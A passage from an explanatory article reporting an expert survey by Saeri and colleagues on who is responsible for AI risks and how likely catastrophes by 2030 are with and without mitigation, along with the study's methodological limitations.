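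The experts rated how responsible several groups were for each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60 per cent of the experts chose the median and at least 90 per cent were within one point of it.

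These answers favour acting upstream. One expert compared AI with social media, where users share false information but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, deployers and users would often act too late or on too small a scale. But they doubt that voluntary efforts are enough while developers compete with each other.

The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate assuming that present practices continue and another assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. With such efforts, their average estimate for competition between developers and states fell from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent. For the concentration of power, it fell from 18 to 11 per cent. The experts evidently thought that people could reduce structural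 risks, but the study can't show how, because the researchers left each expert to imagine the efforts.

There are good reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts. The panel was made up of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

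The responsibility ratings have a different weakness. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for one score that combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. An expert who gave governments a 5 may have believed they could prevent the harm, or only that preventing it was their job.
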